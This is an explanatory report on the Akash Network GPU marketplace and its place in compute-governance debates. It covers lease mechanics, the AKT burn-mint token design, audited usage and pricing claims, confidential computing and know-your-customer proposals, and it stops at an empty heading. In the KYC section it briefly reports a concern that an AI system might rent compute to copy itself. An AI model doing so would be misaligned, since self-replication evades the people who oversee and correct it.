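# Akash Network and decentralized GPU markets in compute governance debates

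## What Akash is, how it works and who runs it

Akash Network is an online marketplace for compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Independent operators, called providers, rent out machines, and customers, called tenants, run their own software on them. Since 2023 the business has focused on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once and so suit AI work. Providers range from data centers to individual GPU owners, according to *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026).

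Akash keeps its accounts on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers share and update by agreed rules, so that none of them can alter it alone. People can buy, sell and spend the ledger's digital token, AKT. Holders can also stake AKT, which means locking it up as security for the honest running of the ledger. Staking earns them rewards and gives them votes.

Compute governance means overseeing AI by tracking, restricting or setting conditions on access to chips and computing power. Akash comes up in debates about it because the marketplace lets strangers trade that access without a single cloud company acting as intermediary. How well that description fits depends on what the ledger records and who can change its rules.

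### From spare servers to GPUs

Greg Osuri and Adam Bozanich founded Overclock Labs, the company that created Akash. Osuri began his career at IBM, designed a cloud system for the health company Kaiser Permanente and founded the hackathon organizer AngelHack, according to CoinDesk's *Greg Osuri*, a speaker profile. He still led Overclock Labs in April 2026, when he appeared on The Smart Economy Podcast's *From AWS to Akash* (2026). Published accounts date the company's founding to 2015 or 2018. The later date cannot be right, because Overclock Labs states in Akash Network's *Cosmos SDK v0.53 Migration* (2024), a funding proposal, that it has paid for development since 2016.

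Akash Network's *AKT* (2020), a proposal from January 2020, introduced the network's token and a plan to pay for the network's security by issuing new tokens. The main network started that September, but the first working version of the cloud service arrived only with a later upgrade, Mainnet 2, which Ly called a minimum viable product in *AKT Token Now On Gate.io Exchange*.

At this stage Akash rented out ordinary servers. A glut of GPUs turned it toward AI. Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, had relied on "miners" who ran GPUs around the clock, but it stopped needing them when it switched to staking in September 2022. *Why Akash Network Is Building An Airbnb For The Cloud* (Abrams, 2023) put the value of the GPUs that had run Ethereum at about $19 billion. AI developers were short of chips, and Osuri wanted to do for these machines what Airbnb did for spare bedrooms. An upgrade on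 17 November 2022 prepared the network for the change (Horn, 2022, *November 2022 Recap*), and Mainnet 6 brought GPUs to the marketplace on 31 August 2023. The Airbnb comparison now fits somewhat less well, because Akash's documentation defines a provider as a data center or infrastructure operator.

### A lease from request to closure

To lease computing power on Akash, a tenant first writes a file listing the containers it wants to run (programs packaged with everything they need), the processors, memory, storage and GPUs they require, any location preference, and the most it will pay. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the tenant then submits this request to the blockchain with a deposit of at least 5 ACT (one ACT is a credit worth about a dollar). The deposit goes into escrow, an account from which the protocol pays the provider gradually, and an order opens on the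 marketplace for about five minutes.

Each provider's software monitors new orders, checks whether the provider's machines meet the requirements, and automatically bids at or below the tenant's maximum price. Most bids arrive within two minutes. Each bid reserves the machine until the tenant decides and requires a deposit, which the bidder gets back afterwards. Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* explains that bidding without a deposit would cause performance and security problems.

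People usually call this a reverse auction because sellers compete for one buyer, which pushes the price down. In a strict auction the lowest bid would win automatically, but here the tenant compares price, location and features and accepts the bid it prefers. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* recommends taking the cheapest offer only for testing and other work that can tolerate failure, and lists suspiciously low prices among the warning signs. A tenant can also restrict an order to providers that have passed a security audit. Akash requires no permanent collateral, only deposits that last as long as a bid or lease, so a provider's main incentive to behave well is the prospect of losing later business.

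Accepting a bid creates the lease on the blockchain and fixes the price. The tenant then sends the provider a manifest, a fuller specification that can include settings and passwords, over a direct encrypted connection. The provider downloads the containers and runs them off the blockchain, usually starting them within a minute. Because the lease is on the blockchain, anyone can look up which address rented what resources from which provider, at what price and for how long. The manifest isn't recorded there, so the ledger gives little idea of what the software did.

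Payment runs block by block, a block being the ledger's unit of time, about six seconds. Suppose a tenant wants one H100, an Nvidia data-center GPU, for 720 hours, and three providers bid $1.80, $1.95 and $2.20 an hour (the prices are illustrative). The cheapest bid comes to $1,296 for the whole period. An hour has 600 blocks, so the escrow account pays out $0.003 per block. If the tenant prefers the second provider for its record of staying online, the same 720 hours cost $1,404, or $108 more. If it takes the cheapest and finishes after 500 hours, it closes the lease, the provider keeps $900 and the remaining $396 goes back to the tenant. (Readers who check such sums against the official documentation should know that its sample lease, 5,000 blocks at 0.0085 ACT, costs 42.5 ACT and not the 4.25 printed there.)

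Either the tenant or the provider can close a lease. A lease also ends when its escrow runs out, and the containers then stop immediately. Akash sends no automatic warning when the balance is low. To switch providers or get a larger machine, a tenant must close the lease and place a new order.

Tenants no longer see much of this machinery. *Akash Mainnet 14* (Murty, 2025) describes an October 2025 upgrade that lets developers sign in with a GitHub or Google account instead of managing cryptographic certificates. They can also pay by credit card.

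### AKT and the burn-mint system

At first tenants could pay only in AKT, whose price moved, so the dollar cost of a lease could change considerably after it was agreed. Akash responded by accepting stablecoins, tokens tied to the dollar, and giving people who staked AKT a share of the fees. Revenue grew, but tenants who paid in stablecoins had no reason to buy AKT, and the stakers' share of fees did not make up for the lost demand, according to *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash*, Akash Network's design document for the present system. Tenants already had stable prices when the burn-mint system went live on 23 March 2026, so it mainly addressed a problem for token holders.

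Akash uses two tokens, AKT and ACT. AKT trades freely. ACT is the credit tenants deposit in their escrow accounts. It has a fixed value of about one dollar, and tenants cannot sell it or send it to each other. To get ACT, a tenant burns AKT, giving it up to the protocol in exchange for ACT of equal dollar value. The protocol values the AKT using a 30-minute average of its market price. On 3 November 2026 AKT traded at $0.61, so $100 of compute required about 164 AKT, and the 720-hour H100 lease would have required about 2,125. For tenants who pay by card, Akash's web console buys the AKT on the market and burns it on their behalf.

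The provider receives ACT with every block, then burns it to obtain AKT at the price at that moment. Akash Network's *BME Testnet Overview* describes these as two separate steps, so earnings hold their dollar value until the provider converts them to AKT. After that, the provider holds a volatile token but still pays for electricity in dollars.

The price of AKT will usually have moved between the tenant's purchase and the provider's conversion, which changes the total supply. In the $100 example, the tenant burned 164 AKT at $0.61. If the price has risen to $0.80 by conversion, the provider gets 125 AKT, and 39 stay out of circulation. If it has fallen to $0.50, the provider is due 200 AKT, 36 more than the tenant burned. The net amount burned per dollar of compute is 1/P₁ − 1/P₂, where P₁ is the price at purchase and P₂ the price at conversion, so it is negative whenever the price falls.

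The company's publicity leaves out that second case. Javed (2026) wrote in *What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash* that every dollar spent on the network permanently reduces supply, but the design document contains a worked example in which supply grows. "Burn" is also a loose term, because the AKT goes into a vault, and the protocol draws on the vault to pay providers before it issues new tokens. The 39 AKT left over in a good week can therefore cover a later shortfall. The system reliably creates a purchase of AKT for each purchase of compute and keeps those tokens off the market until the provider converts its credits. If providers then sell their AKT promptly, much of the support for the price disappears.

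A falling AKT price also threatens the dollar peg. The collateral ratio is the market value of the AKT in the vault divided by the value of all ACT outstanding. At 0.95 the protocol gives a warning, and at 0.90 it stops issuing ACT. It still pays providers after that, and tenants can keep existing leases running with AKT. These margins are thin for a token as volatile as AKT, which Daodu reported had lost 12.1 percent in the week to 3 November. A fall of that size would take the ratio from 1.00 to 0.88, below the point where issuing stops, which is presumably why the designers proposed a starting reserve. Javed reported that a two-week public trial found one bug in this part of the system, which made the protocol skip the warning and go straight to the halt. The developers fixed it before launch.

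### Token votes and the company behind them

AKT holders formally decide on upgrades and spending. Anyone who stakes AKT can vote, and votes are weighted by stake. Most holders stake through validators, the roughly 100 operators who maintain Akash's ledger. Akash runs on a Cosmos blockchain, and on these a validator's vote also covers the stake of any backer who doesn't vote personally. Turnout can therefore be high even when fairly few people vote.

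The same votes control the community pool, a treasury of AKT on the blockchain, and Overclock Labs regularly applies to it for funding. In 2024 the company said it still paid most development costs itself. But it later asked the pool to cover the whole $648,552 labor bill for its core upgrade work in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. It made two proposals, the first for $405,345 and the second, from Overclock Labs (2026), for another $485,767. Together they exceed the labor bill by about $243,000 because both include a cushion against a fall in AKT's price, nearly 50 percent in the second. The company promised to return whatever it did not need. Overclock Labs (2026) asked for $620,342 for support work in the second quarter of 2026.

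Other bodies also draw on the pool. The Decentralized Cloud Foundation, which describes itself as a bridge between community decisions and their professional execution, requested $657,250 for a year's running costs and its own reserve. In 2025, 3.37 million AKT in unused provider incentives went back to the pool, according to Javed's *Q4 2025 Report*.

An earlier acquisition shows how closely token holders and the company can work together. Overclock Labs bought Cloudmos, the maker of a popular tool for renting machines on Akash, in a deal that gave Cloudmos $300,000 in AKT to publish its code. Horn reported in *Overclock Labs Joins Forces With Cloudmos to Advance the Akash Supercloud* that the community pool supplied $200,000 of that after a vote of 94.4 percent in favor. Token holders could have refused, but the company writes most of the software and designs many of the proposals they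 vote on. Some technical changes have also increased the company's influence. In late 2025, Akash added smart contracts (programs that run on the ledger), which Javed's quarterly report describes as a way for the core team to update parts of the network without weeks of coordination among validators.

Unlike an ordinary company, Overclock Labs cannot spend the pool without a vote, and its upgrades take effect only after validators install them. Still, a regulator who wanted to discuss how the marketplace works could contact Overclock Labs.

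### Proposal 346 and the move to Solana

In October 2025 Osuri announced a plan to move Akash from its own blockchain to an established one. The Block reported that his criteria included security and liquidity, and that he called Solana, a large general-purpose blockchain, a "strong contender". Years earlier, Akash Network had announced a plan to connect with Solana, saying its own chain was not built to run smart contracts at scale.

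The simplest argument for the move to Solana is cost. As a separate blockchain, Akash has to pay its own validators, while on Solana it would share an existing set. Daodu reported Akash's projection that the whole marketplace would generate 0.075 SOL a day in Solana fees, or about $7 at the $93 token price he gave. That figure excludes the engineering and audits the move requires, and it depends on Solana's fees staying low, but it would be far less than the cost of paying some 100 validators.

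Proposal 346 put the first step to a vote from 26 October to 2 November 2026. It passed with 97.3 percent in favor on a turnout of 69.4 percent. Holders cast about 60 million AKT in favor and 796,000 against, which implies that just under 90 million were eligible. Turnout was high for Akash. Seth reported in *Akash Network Upgrade Vote Hits 100% "Yes"* that turnout in the Mainnet 14 upgrade vote a year earlier was 42.3 percent with polls still open, above the required minimum of 33.4 percent.

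Akash confirmed "its move to Solana" on the day voting closed (Akash, 2026, *Akash Announces Migration to Solana to Power the Next Generation of AI Infrastructure*), but holders had approved only a version of AKT on Solana and a portal for exchanging old tokens for new ones. The exchange is one for one, lasts two years and works only in that direction. Moving the marketplace, with its orders, leases and escrow accounts, needs a separate vote, for which Akash has set no date. Before that, the plan calls for a trial of at least six weeks with 25 or more providers, followed by a 14-day rehearsal.

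Akash expected to launch the new token two to three weeks after the vote, once it had passed two independent audits. The token appears to have launched, since the company's November recap is titled *November at Akash: AKT on Solana, and an easier first deploy*. The marketplace remains on the old chain because the trial and rehearsal alone would take eight weeks.

The precedents are discouraging for token holders. Daodu noted that Helium's token has lost 81 percent of its value and Render's 89 percent since those two comparable projects moved to Solana, while Solana's own token rose 120 percent. Two cases are too few to establish that the moves caused the losses, but they show that a successful migration doesn't always help the token.

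The move also disrupts how Akash is governed. Staking AKT now secures the ledger and gives holders their votes. Once the marketplace runs on Solana, Solana's validators will provide the security. Osuri told worried holders in 2025 that staking was "evolving into something superior", and hinted at designs that serve purposes other than security. Unless the design he and the token holders settle on includes a new basis for voting, holders will lose the mechanism they used to approve the move.

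## How much AI work runs on Akash, and how well its claims hold up

Akash's size can be measured by the GPUs that providers list, the GPUs that tenants have leased, the deployments that tenants create, or the money they spend. A deployment is a request that may never become a lease. In 2025 these measures moved in quite different directions.

### GPUs listed and leased

About a week after Akash's marketplace added GPUs in August 2023, it had 130, according to CoinChapter, which used charts from the crypto research firm Messari. The bitcoin-mining company Foundry supplied 48 of them. Messari also produced the counts for the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, which TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* summarizes. IndieBuidl's *Akash Network AKT* took the June 2026 figures from the data feed behind Akash's web console.

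| Date | GPUs listed | GPUs leased | Share leased | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 130 | – | – | Messari, via CoinChapter |
| Q4 2025 (average) | about 786 | about 197 | 25% | Worked back from Messari's percentages in TokenPost |
| Q1 2026 (average) | 334 | 84 | 25% | Messari, via TokenPost |
| June 2026 | 249 | 119 | 48% | Akash's data feed, via IndieBuidl |

The published utilization figure for the first quarter of 2026 is 33.7 percent, but 84 of 334 GPUs were leased, or about 25 percent. The error may have come from dividing the leased GPUs by the 250 unleased ones, which gives 33.6 percent.

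The company's own figure for 2025 is higher. Javed's *2025 Year in Review* put average GPU utilization at 60 percent and called it industry-leading. That number is sound for some of the chips that Akash's incentive program paid for. *GPU Capacity Maintenance via Provider Incentive Program*, an Akash Network funding proposal, gives average utilization from December 2024 to November 2025 as 59 percent for H100s, 57 percent for the newer H200s, 62 percent for the older A100s and 56 percent for the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Across all GPUs on the marketplace, utilization was about a quarter by the end of the year. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reported utilization above 80 percent at around that time, which is hard to reconcile with Messari's counts.

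Akash's "industry-leading" claim doesn't hold up either. Bitdeer, a fairly small GPU cloud, had 95 percent of its deployed GPUs in use in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer’s AI Cloud Backlog Reaches $2.9 Billion as GPU Run Rate Holds* (2026).

### Deployments and money

Javed's review also reports that deployment requests rose 466 percent in 2025, to 3,135,110, while new leases rose only 2.2 percent, to 126,025. Roughly one request in 25 therefore led to a lease, compared with more than one in five the year before. Javed attributes the surge to AI agents that rent compute for short tasks, but those tasks would also need leases, which barely increased. Spam may explain part of the surge, since the review mentions a spam attack in March 2025 that the developers countered by adjusting transaction costs.

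The company had mixed up its measures before. Akash Network wrote that leases grew 1,729 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2024. According to Binance (2024), which relayed the company's announcement on X, fees grew 1,729 percent and leases grew 138 percent. The second version is more plausible because the average fee per lease rose 688 percent, so a 1,729 percent increase in leases would have multiplied total fees by 144.

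Spending is the better guide to demand. Tenants spent $1.38 million in 2024 and $3.15 million in 2025. Daily spending peaked at just over $13,000 in February 2025. Lim's *Akash Network Founder Unveils Plan to Scale GPU Supply* reported annual recurring revenue of $4.3 million at about that time, but actual spending for the year was more than a quarter lower.

Lease revenue then fell from $851,700 in the third quarter of 2025 to $460,510 in the fourth and $253,250 in the first quarter of 2026. New leases increased in the last of those quarters, so the typical rental must have become smaller. Javed wrote in *Q1 2026 Report* that Akash had crossed $5 million in compute spending that quarter, but that figure covered the network's whole history. Daily revenue later recovered from an average of $2,297 in February 2026 to $4,950 in May, according to Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue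 Share Proposal*, which projected $7,500 for June.

Even if Akash had earned at its February 2025 peak rate for a full year, it would have taken in only about $4.7 million. CoreWeave, a large specialist GPU cloud, had revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $4.7 million in about three hours. Bitdeer, which has 4,328 GPUs, is a fairer comparison, but its orders are worth about $86 million a year, still nearly 50 times Akash's annualized earnings in May.

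### The claim of 70 to 85 percent savings

Akash's best-known price claim is about inference, which means running a trained model to get answers, rather than the price of a chip. Javed's annual review says inference costs 70 to 85 percent less on Akash than on Amazon's SageMaker. In the company's report for the last quarter of 2025, Javed applied the same percentages to "traditional hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) in general.

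The worked example in the annual review compares OpenAI's price for GPT-4, $15 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), with $2 to $4 for open models on AkashML, Akash's own inference service. That is a saving of 73 to 87 percent, but the models are different and GPT-4 dates from 2023. The comparison also doesn't involve a particular GPU or contract length.

The gap is narrower for the chips themselves. On 25 November 2026, Akash Network quoted $1.67 to $2.73 an hour for data-center GPUs with 80 GB of memory. That class includes the A100 and the faster H100, so an H100 presumably costs near the top of the range. MiningBoard's *Akash Network*, a price tracker, listed the H100 at about $2.56 in June. Spheron, a competing GPU cloud, was asking $3.38 for an H100 without a contract on 26 November, which makes Akash 19 percent cheaper at $2.73.

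Large clouds charge more. Plisio's *Akash Network Explained* gives about $4.33 an hour for an H100 on Amazon, which would make Akash 37 percent cheaper. That figure may be unreliable, because Plisio also gives an Akash price of $1.40, far below MiningBoard's. If $4.33 is correct, Akash would have to charge $1.30 to be 70 percent cheaper, which is less than the company now quotes for any 80 GB chip.

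A customer who can commit for longer may save nothing by using Akash. Spheron reported that one-year H100 contracts rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which is still below MiningBoard's June price for Akash.

During an earlier glut, Osuri told DL News that companies with excess compute were reselling their contracts and that prices kept falling. By 2026 chips were scarce again. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips. When chips are that scarce, owners of spare GPUs have little reason to discount them, on Akash or elsewhere.

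### What runs on the machines

Most of the AI work that Akash publicizes is inference. AkashML, launched in November 2025, runs open models such as Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek V3 on Akash's GPUs. Developers choose a model and receive an API key, without writing a deployment file or choosing a provider. In early 2026 the service was processing 1.7 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter, a site that passes developers' requests to competing model hosts. AMBCrypto reported that the volume had reached 5 billion tokens a day by about May.

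Token counts make the business look larger than it is. At $2 to $4 per million, 1.7 billion tokens a day would bring in $3,400 to $6,800, but all leases on Akash together averaged about $2,800 a day that quarter. Either most of the tokens sell for much less than the advertised price, or AkashML earns much more than it pays for machines.

AkashChat is a website where people can use open models for free. Akash Network says its developer interface opened in August 2024 and was averaging more than 100 million tokens a day within a few months. Usage of a free service shows that the machines work, but not that anyone would pay for them. Akash Agents, added in March 2026, lets people launch ready-made AI agents with one click. Messari observed that daily leases picked up after the release, which fits the pattern of more numerous but smaller rentals.

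Training on Akash has a shorter record. The most prominent project is AT-1, an image model that Akash planned with the startup ThumperAI. Akash Network described a budget of $48,000, paid in AKT, and an open-source release that was still to come, which doesn't show that the model was finished or released. The budget would cover only 23 H100s for a month at the roughly $2.90 an hour that Akash's first incentive program paid for them.

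Until 2026, Akash also had a technical limit: a training run had to fit on one server or tolerate slow connections between several. Large training runs spread a model over many servers, which must constantly exchange data over very fast links such as InfiniBand. Overclock Labs acknowledged in a funding proposal that Akash could not host clusters linked this way without new software, which it listed among its work for the second quarter of 2026.

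### Akash beside other networks

Several other blockchain projects sell GPU time. Render began with 3D graphics, while Aethir focuses on data-center hardware for businesses and, according to BlockEden.xyz, is considerably larger than Akash. Akash's supporters have compared it with rivals other than Aethir. Akash Network's *Proposal to increase Community Pool Tax*, from early 2025, claimed that Akash earned three times as much as Render.

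Another competitor, io.net, claims 300,000 GPUs, according to TXID News' *Akash Network Pitches the Homenode Thesis, Betting Personal GPUs Will Power AI*. That is more than a thousand times the number Akash listed in June 2026, but it is claimed supply and doesn't show how many GPUs customers rent. Akash's number is lower, but anyone can compare it with leases on a public ledger.

Prime Intellect, by contrast, is best known for training models across many sites. It has also been an Akash customer. In 2024, Overclock Labs listed Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Venice.ai among the tenants its subsidized GPUs had attracted. Companies in this field can be both competitors and customers, so adding up their advertised GPUs could count the same machine twice.

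GPU ownership on Akash is more concentrated than the idea of a peer-to-peer market suggests. Six professional operators supplied the 300-odd GPUs in the first incentive program. Home users came later, through Homenode, a test program that opened in February 2026 and lets individuals offer gaming and workstation cards for inference.

Akash cannot yet reliably check that a listed GPU exists and performs as described. In 2024 Overclock Labs postponed a plan to reward anyone who attached GPUs of a given type, until it had a robust way to verify them. In 2026 it acknowledged that tenants still had no trustworthy signal on the ledger of a provider's quality or authenticity, and it was building a verification system to supply one.

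### Who pays for the GPUs

Much of the supply exists because the community pool pays for it. Overclock Labs uses AKT from the pool to contract with operators, usually for a year at a fixed hourly rate. The operators list the machines on the marketplace, and tenants' payments, minus expenses, return to the pool. The first program committed about $5.1 million to 328 GPUs. The second committed $10.3 million to 808, according to Akash Network's *Provider Incentive Pilot 3*. The two commitments total $15.4 million, more than three times what tenants spent on every kind of machine in 2024 and 2025.

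The company's supporters acknowledge the dependence. The early 2025 proposal on the pool's funding credited the growth "in large part" to the two programs. Akash also subsidizes tenants. In September 2025 it raised the free credit for new users from $10 to $100, so some of the recorded demand may come from people trying the service for free.

Javed replies that the program handles money carefully, and points to the 3.37 million AKT it returned in 2025 (3.8 million according to the annual review). The refund shows that the program spent less than it could have, but not that tenants would cover the full cost of the machines. By the time of the third program, the subsidized GPUs had earned nearly 500,000 AKT for the pool.

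As the contracts began to expire, the company warned that popular GPUs would leave the network without more funding. The number of GPUs listed fell by 57.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026. About $1.67 million from the pool was then approved to keep 120 H100s, H200s and A100s for another year.

Those machines provide the best evidence for the company's side. Their utilization rose from 59 percent in February to 72 percent in May, when revenue reached an annual rate of $1.81 million, slightly more than the GPUs cost. But Overclock Labs proposed to keep 10 percent of revenue from ordinary rentals and 30 percent from reserved capacity. At May's rate, those fees would leave the pool about 2 to 24 percent short of breaking even, depending on how much capacity customers reserved. If revenue reached the level projected for June and stayed there, the subsidy would pay for itself.

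### Providers that drop out

The average number of active providers fell from 63 in the last quarter of 2025 to 58 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 61 by June. The second incentive program required community providers to be running at least 99.741 percent of the time, which allows about 22 hours of downtime a year. Akash has no such requirement for the open marketplace.

Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried to rent GPUs on Akash for *Akash Network*, part of a SemiAnalysis rating of GPU clouds. They could not rent an H100 or an H200, and then waited several hours for a bid on an RTX 4090 without receiving one. They concluded that Akash was "basically not ready for any workloads" but could improve its rating quickly by fixing critical problems.

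An order may get no bids because other tenants have already leased the good machines. This explanation is plausible for H100s, but less convincing for gaming cards if the test took place in late 2025, as the 64 providers that Nanos and colleagues counted suggest. About three-quarters of the GPUs on the marketplace were unleased then, so tenants evidently could not always get a GPU that was listed.

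Some remedies are in place. Tenants who use the web console can now set email alerts for a low balance. Since March 2026 the ledger has also been able to record why a lease ended, which should make it possible to count how often providers are at fault.

### Tenants' data and confidential computing

On an ordinary lease, the provider's operating system can read everything in the rented machine's memory. Large cloud providers can do this too, but their customers have to trust only one company. Akash Network's *Confidential Computing*, a 2025 design draft, acknowledged that the problem is particularly serious for Akash because dozens or even hundreds of independent operators own the hardware. In *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash*, Osuri acknowledged that the earlier safeguards were reputation, audits and the assumption that operators had neither the time nor the incentive to look.

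In July 2026 he announced a remedy, confidential computing, which uses hardware isolation to stop a machine's operator from reading the code and data on it. If a tenant adds one line to the deployment file, only providers with suitable hardware can bid. The tenant's software then runs inside a small virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. Data traveling between the processor and the GPU is also encrypted, but data inside the GPU is not, because Nvidia's design treats memory built into the chip package as physically secure.

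The tenant still needs proof that the protection is real, and a procedure called attestation provides it. The tenant sends the machine a random number, and the processor returns a signed report that contains it. The signature shows that the report came from genuine hardware, and the random number shows that it is fresh. The tenant checks the report against certificates from AMD, Intel or Nvidia. Under Akash Network's technical specification, *Confidential Compute via Kata Containers*, providers supply the reporting tool by default, but tenants must check the reports themselves. Osuri acknowledged that his demonstration left out this step.

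Akash Network labels the feature experimental in its documentation and warns that it may change without notice. Tenants can load software only from public registries, so a company with proprietary code has to add it another way after the container starts. Osuri warned that few providers offer the hardware so far and that some requests may get no bids.

H100s and H200s also limit the transfer of protected data between processor and GPU to about 4 GB a second, so filling an H100's memory takes at least 20 seconds. This delays loading a model more than running it. A more serious problem for models too large for a single GPU is that the direct links between these GPUs carry data unencrypted. Encrypting those links requires Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

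## The case for open compute and the case for checking customers

Osuri argues that people should be able to rent GPUs without anyone's permission. Supporters of know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require businesses to verify their customers' identities, argue that anyone renting enough GPUs to train a leading AI model should have to identify themselves first. Both sides believe that compute largely determines who can build advanced AI.

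### Osuri's argument for open access

Osuri's case begins with the concentration of the cloud market. In Blockworks' *Cloud computing is operated by an anti-competitive oligopoly, says Osuri*, he says everyone pays a "cloud tax" because half of what people spend on online subscriptions goes to cloud companies. A post on Akash Network's website names the dominant firms as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The 50 percent figure looks far too high. Software companies typically keep 70 to 80 percent of their revenue after paying for hosting and customer support, so their cloud bills can hardly exceed 30 percent. The market is concentrated, though specialist clouds such as CoreWeave have grown alongside the big three. Akash also doesn't ease the tighter bottleneck in AI chips, because its providers, like most of the industry, depend on Nvidia for them.

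He also objects to hidden prices. Bacudo (2026), in *Akash launches forward market for future GPU capacity*, quotes him as saying that outside the best-funded labs "you can't see what compute really costs". Akash's bids and leases are public, and Osuri told Blockworks that Overclock Labs does not control the price. Large clouds also publish list prices, and the main thing they keep private is the discounts they negotiate with big customers. The community pool has paid for much of Akash's supply, so Akash's prices are not purely market prices.

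In Orchid's *Akash Network’s Greg Osuri on Decentralizing Cloud Computing* (2021), Osuri saw no reason for a middleman to profit when unused machines and willing customers both existed. But middlemen do some useful work. A conventional cloud company vouches for its hardware, answers for failures, and can find out who its customers are.

A line above Abrams' 2023 article on Akash read, "Whoever controls the GPUs, controls the AI." Osuri made a similar case on the podcast Software Engineering Daily in 2024. He said Amazon would not rent scarce GPUs to a small company without a multi-year commitment worth millions of dollars. He mentioned a Columbia University researcher who could not get A100s from Amazon and found them on Akash at a price he could pay. The typical tenant was a funded startup spending $50 to $200 an hour. Customers like these mostly gain the ability to run, adapt and study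 models. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips joined by fast links, along with data, engineers and capital that no marketplace supplies.

Osuri concludes that access should be "permissionless." He told the podcast that developers who build on Akash need not fear that a cloud company's board will decide to enter their line of business and cut them off. This is his best point, since a supplier that competes with its customers has a motive to refuse them service. But it is a better argument for banning arbitrary refusals than for allowing anonymity. A government could forbid cloud companies from turning away paying customers, or fund public computing centers, and still require everyone to show identification. A market open to everyone also admits people whom other sellers refused for good reason.

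He doesn't object to all screening. Akash offers providers optional moderation tools that check federal databases and filter out unwanted work, and he told the podcast, "You don't want nefarious actors using your data center". He leaves the decision to each provider, so a tenant rejected by one can accept another's bid. These remarks don't establish whether he would accept a legal duty to identify customers. He has testified to California legislators about a blockchain bill, AB 2658, but his summary of the testimony concerns the legal uncertainty facing blockchain companies.

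Osuri's claims are worth checking because he has a commercial interest in the argument. He runs Overclock Labs, and leases on Akash lead to purchases of AKT. In the 2024 interview, he expected Akash to add 500 to 600 regions by the end of the year. In June 2026, it had 61 active providers.

### AI computing in homes

Osuri also wants to spread AI computing across more locations. The abstract of his 2025 talk, *Distributed Computing Architectures as a Solution to AI's Energy Crisis*, cites estimates that AI will use 600 terawatt-hours a year by 2040 and criticizes the largest clouds for concentrating that demand in a few places. In April 2026 he told The Smart Economy Podcast that energy, not chips, might become the main constraint, and that homes could serve as energy nodes for AI.

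Javed makes the case for Akash in *The Home Is the New Datacenter*. New data centers need power, zoning approval and water, and local opposition slows them down. Homes already have electrical connections, and many contain gaming GPUs that sit idle most of the day. Javed cites as support a project by Nvidia, the startup Span and the homebuilder PulteGroup, which plan to attach cabinets of up to 16 GPUs to new houses and credit the owners' utility bills. Span expects a 100-home pilot in 2026. Akash's Homenode needs no new hardware or construction, so renters can also take part.

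Moving chips into homes doesn't reduce the electricity they use. It avoids one very large grid connection, but power stations still have to generate the energy and neighborhood lines to carry it. The power involved is also small so far. At 600 watts per GPU, Span's whole pilot would draw just under one megawatt with every cabinet full, while the largest AI data centers draw hundreds of megawatts.

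Overclock Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026) for Homenode cover only two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, although Javed writes of millions of idle machines. The cards have 24 and 32 GB of memory respectively and rely on home internet connections, so they suit small models and work that can wait. Osuri himself gave "asynchronous" background jobs as the use for home machines.

### The cloud as a checkpoint

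*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government make cloud companies identify customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model, meaning a highly capable one that could be dangerous. Egan and Heim chose the cloud partly because most AI developers cannot afford their own data centers and rent instead, usually from American companies. Cloud companies already count chip-hours for billing, so they can estimate a customer's total compute without looking at its code or data. They can also stop service at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after export.

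The full checks would begin when a customer's total compute reached a threshold, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Egan and Heim suggest starting at the amount used for models like GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million, and revising the figure as methods improve. Only a handful of models had reached that level when Egan and Heim wrote. Cloud companies would track each customer's total, issue warnings at points such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without completing the checks.

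A customer would have to provide proof of incorporation, name its directors and identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The cloud company would check these details against official registries, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and watch for usage that didn't fit the answer. It would report high-risk customers to the government. These might include a company on the Entity List (foreign organizations under special US export restrictions), one with unclear funding, or one that asked for far more compute than the leading models need.

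Another reason to require a legal identity, according to Egan and Heim, is that an AI system acting on its own might try to rent compute to copy itself. This concern applies to Akash if, as Javed believes, AI agents already rent compute there.

Small users would be exempt from the full checks because collecting information on every customer would burden the industry and produce too much information to use. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. They accept that the threshold would miss some small models that already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and that other safeguards would have to address those. They also suggest adding a light identity check for all cloud customers, so small users might avoid the full checks but still have to identify themselves.

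Egan and Heim's comparison with banking shows how such a scheme could fail. US banks largely ignored their duty to report big cash transactions until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers then began splitting transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could likewise split a project among several clouds. Cloud companies could catch this by comparing records, but antitrust law may restrict that. A customer's stated purpose is also hard to verify, especially where confidential computing prevents the cloud company from seeing the workload. The scheme also leaves out inference, even though someone can misuse a finished model without training anything.

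At Akash's present size, this proposal barely conflicts with Osuri's argument. In 2025, all tenants together spent about 6 percent of what GPT-4 is estimated to have cost to train, so the startups and researchers he describes would be far below the threshold. His argument conflicts more with identity checks that also apply to small customers.

### Identity duties and export controls

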